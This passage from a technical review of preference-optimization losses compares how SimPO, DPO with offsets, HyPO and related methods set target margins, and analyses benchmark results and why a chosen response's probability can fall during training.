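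*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and shows that the push stays strong after the chosen response has become more likely than the rejected one. It says the push lasts until the margin reaches $\gamma/\beta$, but by its own formula the push at that point is still half its maximum. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, makes the push stop at a certain margin.

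### Removing the target

Meng and colleagues trained SimPO with $\gamma$ set to zero in two settings, both with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In the first, Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned a base model on example dialogues and then trained it on the existing response pairs in UltraFeedback. In the second, Mistral-Instruct, they started from a released chat model and made new pairs from its output. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

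The table shows win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 and against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions.

| | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-Base** | | | |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| SimPO without a target | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| **Mistral-Instruct** | | | |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
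| SimPO without a target | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

Removing the target lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base, nearly three quarters of SimPO's lead over DPO, but by only 1.2 points on Mistral-Instruct, less than a quarter of the lead. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points for SimPO's raw win rates. The raw win rate fell by 6.5 points on Mistral-Base, far more than that standard deviation, and by 0.6 points on Mistral-Instruct, well below it.

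The test on Mistral-Base removed a tuned target of 0.8 nats per token, while the test on Mistral-Instruct removed one of only 0.12. The low tuned target for Mistral-Instruct suggests that a wide target did not help there. Meng and colleagues picked each $\gamma$ from six values between 0.3 and 1.6, which gives the tuned runs a slight advantage over a single run at zero.

Length normalization mattered more than the target margin. Removing the division by length while keeping the target lowered the length-controlled win rate to 11.9% on Mistral-Base and 19.1% on Mistral-Instruct, below DPO in both settings. Without length normalization, the models wrote long, repetitive text.

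### Raising the target

Meng and colleagues next varied $\gamma$ on Mistral-Base. Preference accuracy on held-out pairs rose with each increase, but the length-controlled win rate rose at first and then fell. As with $\lambda$ in RMO, preference accuracy was a poor guide to the best setting. As $\gamma$ increased, the rewards of the chosen responses also spread over a wider range, and the average log-likelihood of those responses dropped.

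In the lower part of the range, raising the target margin made the chosen responses less likely but increased the win rate. After the win rate peaked, raising the margin further lowered both, and Meng and colleagues warn that the model can eventually degenerate.

Meng and colleagues hypothesize that setting $\gamma$ involves a trade-off between approximating the true rewards accurately and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated. SimPO ranks responses by their average log-probability, so widening the reward gap between paired responses also changes the probabilities from which the model generates text. They left the trade-off for future work, so their experiment shows that the two trends occur together but not that the fall in likelihood causes the fall in win rate.

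The sweep shows that a higher target margin lowers the likelihood of chosen responses, but it compares trained models only with one another, whereas likelihood displacement is a fall relative to the model before training. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) plots log-probabilities during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It compares SimPO with a loss that also constrains the log-probabilities, and reports that the constraint reduced the decline in probability.

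SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues say the drift is limited in practice by a small learning rate, varied training data, and the tendency of large models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out chosen responses and found it reasonably small, and with proper tuning they saw no collapse. But they caution that without a reference model, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

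SimPO lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in all four main settings of the SimPO paper. The drop was largest for Llama-3-Instruct, from 68.7% to 50.7%. The paper suggests this may be because training widens the margin without making the chosen responses more likely. The target margin alone can't explain the drop, because DPO, which has no target margin, lowered the same model's score to 49.8%.

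### Later tests of the target

The original results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, reproduced one of them by retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Meng and colleagues' later settings, a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3. Their length-controlled win rate was 51.9%, compared with 53.7% in the original, and their raw win rate was 47.4%, compared with 47.5%.

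Li and Xu also varied the target. They kept the form of SimPO's loss but replaced the average log-probability in its reward with a measure of how evenly a response spreads its information over its tokens. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Before preference training, the rates were 45.8% for Llama and 19.2% for Mistral.

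| $\gamma/\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.6 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.3 | 32.6 | 30.6 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 30.9 | 26.4 |

Li and Xu conclude that their results follow the same pattern as the original sweep, improving at first and eventually degrading as the target margin increases. Their results support this only weakly. They estimate the error from training and evaluation at about 2.5 points, and the Llama results at targets of 0.3 and above differ by less than 4 points. On Mistral, the lowest target scored best, so there was no initial improvement. Mistral's low score at 0.7 may have a cause other than the target margin, because Mistral was trained on responses written by Llama and that run produced answers almost three times as long as the runs at neighboring targets.

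Li and Xu also report that the log-probability of chosen responses falls as the target rises. This agrees with Meng and colleagues, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because Li and Xu use a different reward. Their reward depends on the spread of the token log-probabilities and on how sharply they bend from one token to the next. If every token in a response becomes less likely by the same factor, neither quantity changes. Their loss therefore doesn't penalize a uniform fall in likelihood, whereas the same fall would lower SimPO's reward for the chosen response.

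Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, used SimPO's reward to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 as the judge. On data where the two responses had similar rewards, the win rate was 49.5% with a $\gamma$ of 1, 46.9% with 3 and 3.2% with 6. On data with larger reward differences, the win rate barely changed, at 30.2%, 30.7% and 31.5% for the same values of $\gamma$. They conclude that the right target depends on the data. Two similar responses share many tokens, so the few that differ have to supply the whole margin.

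That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because Fan and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 2 for the similar pairs and 10 for the others. The targets were therefore 0.5, 1.5 and 3 nats per token for the similar pairs, but only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the others. The run that collapsed had a target of 3, at which typical chosen tokens are 20 times as likely as rejected ones. The highest target on the other data corresponds to a ratio of only 1.8, so those models might also have collapsed with a target of 3.

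The later tests confirm that a target can be too high, and the Pythia result shows how badly training can then fail. They give less support to the claim that some target is better than none, because neither study reports a run with $\gamma$ at zero. The main evidence for that claim is still Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Base result. The 2026 experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, from the same period as those in the original experiments, so the best target for larger and newer models remains unknown.

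### Margins from ratings in reward models

A single target treats a slightly better response like a far better one. Meta's developers had already addressed this in reward models. For *Llama 2* (2023), they asked raters to say whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They then subtracted a margin $m(r)$, which grew with the rating, inside the reward model's loss:

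$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - m(r)\big).$$

The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. Larger margins improved accuracy further on those pairs but reduced it on pairs with similar responses.

Meta later dropped the term because its improvements diminished with more data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that using preference strength in training has not become standard practice. Most developers reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response.

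The margin term's effect on a reward model is weak evidence about likelihood displacement. A reward model only scores responses, so widening the gap between two scores cannot make it less likely to generate the better one. In DPO, the scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so the margin term acts on the model that generates the text.

### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues brought the idea to DPO by giving each pair an offset

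$$\Delta = \alpha \, f\big(\text{score}(y^+) - \text{score}(y^-)\big),$$

where the scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier and $f$ is an increasing function. They justify the offset with a probabilistic reading of the Bradley-Terry model. If each response's reward carries random noise from a Gumbel distribution, DPO's $\sigma(\beta m)$ is the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is higher. With the offset, $\sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$ is the probability that it is higher by at least $\Delta$.

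In their main experiments, $f$ is the natural logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. Writing $d$ for the difference in scores, the loss then simplifies to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m - \log d) = \log\big(1 + d\, e^{-\beta m}\big).$$

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so this offset requires a wider margin than DPO only when the difference is above 1. At the start of training, the factor in the pair's weight is $d/(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the difference. It is 0.67 for a difference of 2, 0.50 for a difference of 1, as in DPO, and 0.09 for a difference of 0.1. The method therefore gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner and very little to close ones.

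The offset is negative more often in some tasks than in others. In the first experiment, the model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A classifier gave negative reviews scores from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones scores from 1.5 to 2. A pair with one positive and one negative review therefore gets an offset between 0 and 0.69, while two reviews of the same tone always get a negative offset. In the summarization experiment, raters scored summaries on a seven-point scale. Summaries one point apart get an offset of zero and those six points apart get 1.8, so the offset is never negative with whole-number scores.

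For the movie reviews, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs. They compared the new loss with DPO and with SLiC-HF, a version of the hinge loss with a fixed margin. Both forms of DPO used $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the average positive sentiment of the output, from 0 to 1, and the KL divergence from the starting model.

| Pairs | SLiC-HF: sentiment / KL | DPO: sentiment / KL | With offset: sentiment / KL |
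|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.81 / 3.56 | 0.83 / 4.13 | 0.87 / 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 / 209 | 0.86 / 32.3 | 0.89 / 18.7 |

The offset improved sentiment by 0.03 to 0.04 over DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals for sentiment do not overlap. The average KL divergence was also lower, but those intervals overlap. Amini and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and identified the runs that no other run beat on both measures. The offset was used in all of these runs with 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and in 66% of them with 7,500 pairs.

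In a second task, they trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write non-toxic continuations of toxic prompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while DPO with the offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were closer. The offset is again the logarithm of a difference between classifier scores. If those scores are probabilities, no difference can exceed 1, so the offset never sets a wider margin than DPO does. The gain would then come from giving less weight to close pairs.

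The summarization results are less clear. Amini and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare summaries of 100 test posts. The model trained with the offset won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons with the DPO model at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

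They measured rewards, KL divergence and win rates, but not how the log-probabilities of chosen responses changed. On the movie reviews, they also tried setting the offset with the plain difference in scores instead of its logarithm, which made the offset always positive and raised its maximum from 0.69 to 2. Both versions reached a sentiment of about 0.8, but the larger offsets moved the model further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of around 1 compared with 0.4 for the logarithm.

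## The reference model as a target margin, and margins set pair by pair

Adding a target margin to DPO has the same effect on a pair as changing the reference model. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's raw margin and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, so that the relative margin is $m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$. The DPO loss with an offset $\gamma$ is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\big) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - (\Delta_{\text{ref}} + \gamma/\beta)\big]\Big).$$

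The right-hand side is plain DPO with a reference model whose raw margin is higher by $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an offset of $\gamma = 1$ has the same effect as a reference model that favors the chosen response by 10 nats more.

This holds for each pair separately, but a single reference model can't always reproduce a constant offset across a dataset. Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and A to C. A reference model that raises the first two margins by 10 nats must raise the margin between A and C by 20, but a constant offset would raise it by only 10.

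Plain DPO therefore already has a target for every pair, which is the reference model's raw margin. The target is negative whenever the reference model favors the rejected response, which is common. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, measured how often this happens on UltraFeedback with three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Even the version trained with SimPO favored the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

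### DPO as soft margin ranking

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, connect these targets to the margin ranking loss, $\max(0,\, t - (s^+ - s^-))$, which developers use to train systems that rank items by score. The loss is zero once the better item's score $s^+$ leads the other by the target $t$. Dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ and letting $\beta$ grow without limit gives

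$$\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta),$$

a margin ranking loss with log-probabilities as scores and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ as the target. Ordinary ranking losses have a target of at least zero. With a negative target, the loss can reach zero while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

At the usual values of $\beta$, DPO is much softer than this limit. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference margin is −10 nats, the pair's weight when the raw margin reaches zero is still 0.027, more than half its starting value. If the reference margin is −50 nats, the weight at that point is only 0.00067. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 47 nats for the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so both kinds of pair are common.

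Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the raw margin of RLHF's best policy is positive for every pair. That margin is $\Delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap, so it is negative when the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough.

The condition seems too strong. If the data contain votes in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the DPO loss on a pair is lowest at $\beta m = \Delta r$. This gives RLHF's raw margin, whether positive or negative. The two methods differ in the over-fitting case that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described, where every vote on a pair goes the same way, but this also happens on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. The argument does show that DPO and RLHF can share an optimum at which the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one.

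Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of their pairs violate the condition, but this figure depends on the scale of the rewards. In their data, $\Delta r/\beta$ averages only 0.2 nats, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the average reward gap is 0.02. If the rewards were on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of that size would mean that raters pick the better response 50.5% of the time, which is implausible for a dataset that pairs the best and worst of five responses. The rewards are probably on a different scale, and the true share of violations may be lower.

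A raw margin can also be negative simply because the chosen response is longer, which is not a mistake. If the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and each token has a probability of about 0.37, the raw margin is about −100 nats. To bring it to zero by changing only the chosen response's probability, training would have to raise that response's typical token probability to 0.61. SimPO avoids this problem by using per-token averages, but corrections that work with raw margins do not.

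### Constrained preference optimization

To push raw margins above zero, Yang and colleagues add $\gamma$ times the average raw margin to RLHF's objective. After some approximation, this leads to DPO with an offset for each pair:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

The method is called constrained preference optimization (CPO). The same abbreviation was already used for contrastive preference optimization, a 2024 method from machine translation that doesn't use a reference model. In most comparison tables, CPO refers to the older method.

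The formula as printed is unusable for whole responses. A response with a log-probability of −100 nats has a probability of about $10^{-44}$, so its reciprocal would far exceed any margin and keep every pair at its maximum weight. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities. With an average token probability of 0.37, for example, their setting of $\gamma = 0.25$ would give an offset of about 1.4. The offset depends on how unlikely the two responses are, not on which one the reference model favors.

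Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the constrained loss and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, the constrained loss scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. The 90% confidence interval for the constrained loss on Arena-Hard overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's. The AlpacaEval baselines are unusually weak. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.9% for DPO and 55.6% for SimPO with the same model and data.

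The gains were larger with a deliberately damaged reference model. Yang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from part of the data, then used the rest for preference training. The table shows length-controlled win rates with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs with a negative reference margin | DPO | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
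| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

During training, DPO left more pairs above the reference margin but below zero than the constrained loss did, as the theory predicts. But the policy also started from the damaged model, so any loss that moved the policy further might have helped. A run with one constant offset for all pairs would have tested whether the pair-by-pair formula matters.

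Yang and colleagues derive another loss, E-CPOC, from the requirement that every raw margin be at least $\gamma$. It replaces the reference margin in DPO with

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(e^{\tau \Delta_{\text{ref}}} + e^{\tau\gamma}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls the smoothness. This is a smooth version of the larger of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\gamma$. They did not test E-CPOC, but Yuan and colleagues had published the same target three months earlier, in both a smooth and a sharp form, and trained models with it.

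### HyPO: no target below zero

The method of Yuan and colleagues is Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. In its basic form, it replaces the reference margin by the larger of zero and that margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, the loss is the same as DPO's. If not, the loss depends only on the policy's raw margin, which is equivalent to DPO with an offset of $-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}$.

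HyPO is meant to prevent what Yuan and colleagues call "premature satisfaction", in which DPO's gradient shrinks because the policy ranks a pair less badly than the reference model does, even though it still ranks the pair wrongly. The table shows how the weight of a pair with a reference margin of −30 nats changes as the policy's raw margin grows, with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

| Policy's raw margin (nats) | DPO's weight | HyPO's weight |
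|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| −10 | 0.012 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.00067 | 0.012 |

At a margin of −10 nats, the policy is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO's weight has already fallen by three quarters, while HyPO's is six times as large as DPO's.

Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback with DPO and HyPO separately, using identical settings. The raw margin was positive for 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO, so almost 40% still had a negative margin after HyPO. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the judge preferred the HyPO model's answers 55.9% of the time, which is well above chance for that many prompts.

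Their main benchmark results combine the clipped margin with two other changes, a reference model already trained with SimPO and an added constant target of 10 nats. On the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across both kinds of win rate. The clipped margin alone beat DPO by 4.7 points, about half of that gain.

HyPO does not correct for length, which may have affected its results on Mistral-Instruct, one of the four main settings. There, the full method raised the raw win rate by 16.5 points over DPO but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8, which suggests that the answers became longer. Yuan and colleagues also warn that when the reference model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, HyPO pushes harder toward the wrong answer than DPO does.

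Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping rule as a baseline, and it scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.0% for their constrained loss. They don't give a DPO result for the undamaged reference model under the same judge, so we can't tell from this test whether clipping improved on DPO.

### Four rules for setting the target

HyPO sets a pair's target from the frozen reference model alone. Other rules set it from the policy's progress during training or the content of the responses. All of them use a loss of the form $-\log \sigma(g - \gamma_i)$, where $g$ is the reward gap and $\gamma_i$ is the target for pair $i$.

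| Method | Reward gap $g$ | Target $\gamma_i$ | Pairs with the widest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDPO | SimPO's | A constant plus $\alpha$ times the standardized relative margin | Those whose relative margin has grown most |
| Dynamic target margins | DPO's or SimPO's | The value that minimizes the loss plus a penalty for unequal targets | Those with the widest reward gaps |
| AMaPO | SimPO's | Positive below the batch average, otherwise zero | Those furthest below the average |
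| Structure-aware DPO | DPO's | $\tau$ times the semantic distance between the responses | Those with the least similar responses |

### Wider targets for pairs that are already far apart

Wu and colleagues derive AlphaDPO by reading SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. The reference term then becomes a constant, which they identify with SimPO's target $\gamma$, but this constant is zero. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a uniform model gives every response an average log-probability of $-\log V$ per token, so the two responses' averages cancel. The reading therefore explains SimPO only without its target. Wu and colleagues respond that a reward model scored the two responses differently, which is true but doesn't affect the responses' probabilities under a uniform model.

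AlphaDPO criticizes SimPO's constant target for ignoring differences between pairs. It sets a target for each pair by multiplying the uniform distribution by $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\alpha$, which raises the target on pairs where the policy has moved furthest in the right direction. The target is treated as a constant when computing gradients, because otherwise training can lower the loss by lowering the target. Without this precaution, the length-controlled win rate on one Llama model fell from 58.7% to 2.7%. The full method beat SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points in four settings.

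They also tried setting the target from the reference model's margin. On Mistral-Instruct, the win rate was 28.6% when the target rose with the reference margin, as in DPO, and 32.2% when the target fell as the reference margin rose, compared with 30.2% for SimPO. The second variant gives larger targets to pairs that the reference model misranks, as HyPO does. On Llama, both variants scored 56.3%, slightly above SimPO.

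*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* also raises the target for pairs that already have a large reward gap, but for a different reason. A small gap may mean that the label is unreliable, so the method lowers the target on such pairs to keep the model from fitting noise. Lowering a target always reduces the loss, most quickly on pairs with small gaps. A penalty for unequal targets stops them from falling without limit. The resulting target rises with the reward gap along an S-shaped curve.

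Adding the rule to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 points on Llama and Gemma, 1.9 on Mistral and 5.7 on Qwen. A test with flipped labels gives little support to the idea that the rule works mainly by protecting against wrong labels. If it did, its advantage should have grown as more labels were flipped. Instead, the gain on Mistral, averaged over AlpacaEval's two win rates and Arena-Hard, was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of them flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped.

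### Wider targets for pairs that lag behind

Deng and colleagues, who propose AMaPO, argue that a good target margin should strengthen the updates on misranked pairs and weaken them on pairs the model already ranks correctly. DPO does neither because its target comes from a frozen reference model, and SimPO keeps pushing on correctly ranked pairs because it uses the same target for every pair.

AMaPO compares each pair's reward gap $g$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the gaps in its batch:

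$$d = \max\left(\frac{\mu - g}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \beta e^{d} & \text{if } d > 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } d = 0. \end{cases}$$

When the batch mean is positive, a pair above it has no target, and a pair just below it has a target of about $\beta$. Because the cutoff is the mean rather than zero, some correctly ranked pairs also get a target. When the mean is negative, the formula reverses this and gives positive targets to the pairs above the mean.

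Deng and colleagues report that AMaPO's length-controlled win rates were 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO's in four settings, although raw win rates differed by at most 1.1 points. They also found AMaPO 4.7 and 7.1 points better than AlphaDPO on models they had fine-tuned from base models, but within half a point of it on released chat models.

In another experiment that bears on over-fitting, they removed the rule that gives well-ranked pairs a target of zero. On the fine-tuned Llama base model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%, as the over-fitting argument predicts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, though the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Relaxing the pressure on pairs that are already far apart therefore does not always improve results.

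AlphaDPO and dynamic target margins widen the target margin on pairs where AMaPO removes it, yet all three methods beat SimPO by similar amounts on most models. Something other than the stated reasons, such as a better average target or extra tuning, must therefore account for at least some of the gains.

### Narrower targets for similar responses

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that a low DPO loss does not guarantee correct rankings if some pair's two responses get almost equal scores from every model that training could produce. A model that ranks such a pair wrongly has nearly the same loss as one that ranks it correctly. Mohri and Zhong also prove that requiring a margin between the two scores restores a guarantee, with an error term that grows if the model can't reach the margin.

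This is a worst-case result. Mohri and Zhong also show that no added margin is needed on a finite dataset if the model can rank every pair correctly and scale up its scores. In DPO, the scores are implicit rewards, so a correct ranking means a positive relative margin, but the raw margin can still be negative.

They argue that a uniform margin forces a model to learn spurious differences between responses that mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues also link pairs of similar responses to likelihood displacement. Structure-aware DPO therefore makes the margin proportional to the semantic distance between the two responses, measured, for example, as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

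Among the 20% of UltraFeedback test pairs with the most similar responses, a Llama-3-8B model ranked 70% correctly after structure-aware DPO, 65% after SimPO and 59% after DPO. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an automatic judge preferred the structure-aware DPO version's answers to the DPO version's 58.5% of the time.

The rule requires less separation than a uniform target does, but at least as much as DPO, because DPO's offset is zero and the structure-aware offset is never negative. In an experiment on synonyms, Mohri and Zhong trained models on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO stalled at a reward margin of about 1.7, while structure-aware DPO reached 6.3. They present the lower loss of structure-aware DPO as a success, but it also separated the synonyms much more widely. The offset is small for similar responses, so it is unlikely to explain so large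 a difference, and the two runs may have differed in other ways.

### What happened to the chosen responses

Like RMO's auxiliary term, these targets affect only the size of a pair's update and not its direction.

Only Wu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues report the likelihood of chosen responses in their main results. Wu and colleagues found that it hardly changed as they varied $\alpha$, whereas raising SimPO's constant target lowered it. This suggests that redistributing the targets lowers the likelihood of chosen responses less than raising all the targets does.

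Deng and colleagues varied $\beta$, which scales both the rewards and the targets in AMaPO. As $\beta$ increased, the most common likelihood of chosen responses fell, while preference accuracy and the win rate rose until $\beta$ was about 3 and then declined. Meng and colleagues' sweep of SimPO's target showed the same pattern. Like that sweep, both sets of likelihood results compare trained models only with each other, so they do not measure likelihood displacement.

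## What one training step does to the chosen response's probability

Whether a training step raises or lowers the chosen response's probability depends on how the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities relate. These gradients are $g_+ = \nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ for the chosen response and $g_- = \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ for the rejected one. Each has one number per model parameter and points in the direction that raises its log-probability fastest.

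### The condition for a fall

A DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta c\,(g_+ - g_-)$, where $c = \beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the pair's weight. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(|g_+|^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-\big),$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(g_+ \cdot g_- - |g_-|^2\big).$$

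Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $\eta c\,|g_+ - g_-|^2$. A square is never negative, so a small step on a pair never narrows its margin. The chosen response has no such guarantee. The term $|g_+|^2$ comes from pushing the chosen response up, and $g_+ \cdot g_-$ is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever

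$$g_+ \cdot g_- > |g_+|^2.$$

Researchers call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. The inner product equals $|g_+|\,|g_-|$ times the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the chosen response's probability falls only if the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer.

The two gradients often point in similar directions because both responses answer the same prompt in the same language and many parameters affect both. Their lengths depend on how well the model predicts each response. A token produces a large gradient when the model gives it a low probability, and almost none when that probability is close to 1. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which often precedes DPO, makes their tokens more predictable and so tends to shorten $g_+$.

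The table shows the changes from one step, in multiples of $\eta c$, for a model with two parameters and $g_+ = (1, 0)$. The three rejected gradients point in the same direction but differ in length.

| $g_-$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.5) | −0.20 | −0.49 | +0.29 |
| (0.9, 0.375) | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.25) | +0.40 | +0.18 | +0.22 |

With the longest rejected gradient, both responses become less likely. If the gradients stayed the same throughout training, each 10-nat increase in the margin would lower the chosen response's log-probability by about 6.9 nats, which divides its probability by about 1,000. With the shortest rejected gradient, both responses become more likely. With the middle one, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response less likely, as most people expect from DPO.

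### Why an added margin term cannot start the fall

RMO's auxiliary term, an offset in DPO and HyPO's clipped margin all change a pair's weight $c$ but not the direction of its update. The number of nats that the chosen response loses per nat of margin is

$$\frac{g_+ \cdot g_- - |g_+|^2}{|g_+ - g_-|^2},$$

which does not contain $c$. In the first row of the table it is 0.69, however strong the added term is. If a DPO step on a single pair would raise the chosen response, a small step with the added term raises it too.

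With a single pair and very small steps, all these losses move the model along the same path throughout training, and the weight $c$ only determines how quickly. An added term can therefore speed up a fall in the chosen response's probability that DPO has already begun. It can also prolong the fall by moving the model further along that path before $c$ becomes small.

The size of this effect depends on RMO's settings for DPO, which are $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 125$, with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Suppose a pair starts at the median margin, its gradients stay fixed, and training uses plain gradient descent. Under DPO alone, widening the relative margin from 50 to 60 nats takes 1.7 times as many steps as the first 50 nats. Adding RMO's term cuts the steps for those last 10 nats by a factor of about 11. With the gradients in the first row, the last 10 nats of widening lower the chosen response's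 log-probability by 6.9 nats with or without RMO's term, but a run with DPO alone may end before it gets that far.

### Where this argument stops holding

SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, so its step points along $g_+/|y^+| - g_-/|y^-|$. The chosen response then falls if

$$g_+ \cdot g_- > \frac{|y^-|}{|y^+|}\,|g_+|^2.$$

With the gradients in the first row of the table, the chosen response's probability rises instead of falling if the rejected response is more than 20% longer than the chosen one, and falls further if the rejected response is shorter. SimPO's target margin still only rescales the step, so adding one cannot make the probability start falling on a single pair either.

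The argument is also weaker for real training, in which thousands of pairs share the same parameters. The chosen response of pair $j$ then changes by

$$\eta \sum_i c_i \; g_{+,j} \cdot (g_{+,i} - g_{-,i}),$$

a sum over every pair $i$ in the batch. Suppose pair A's own update raises its chosen response by 0.10 per unit of weight, and pair B's update lowers that same response by 0.05. With equal weights of 1, the response rises by 0.05. If an added term triples B's weight and leaves A's alone, the response falls by 0.05. The added term has now started a fall that DPO would not have caused, and a different change in the weights could just as well prevent one. RMO's term does shift the balance between pairs, since it matters most, relative to DPO, on those that are already far apart.

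Ren and Sutherland (2024) observed such influence between examples in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models on chosen responses and tracked the probability that the models would answer one training question with the response to another. That probability kept rising, although no training example paired the two. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of influence for updates that lower a response's probability.

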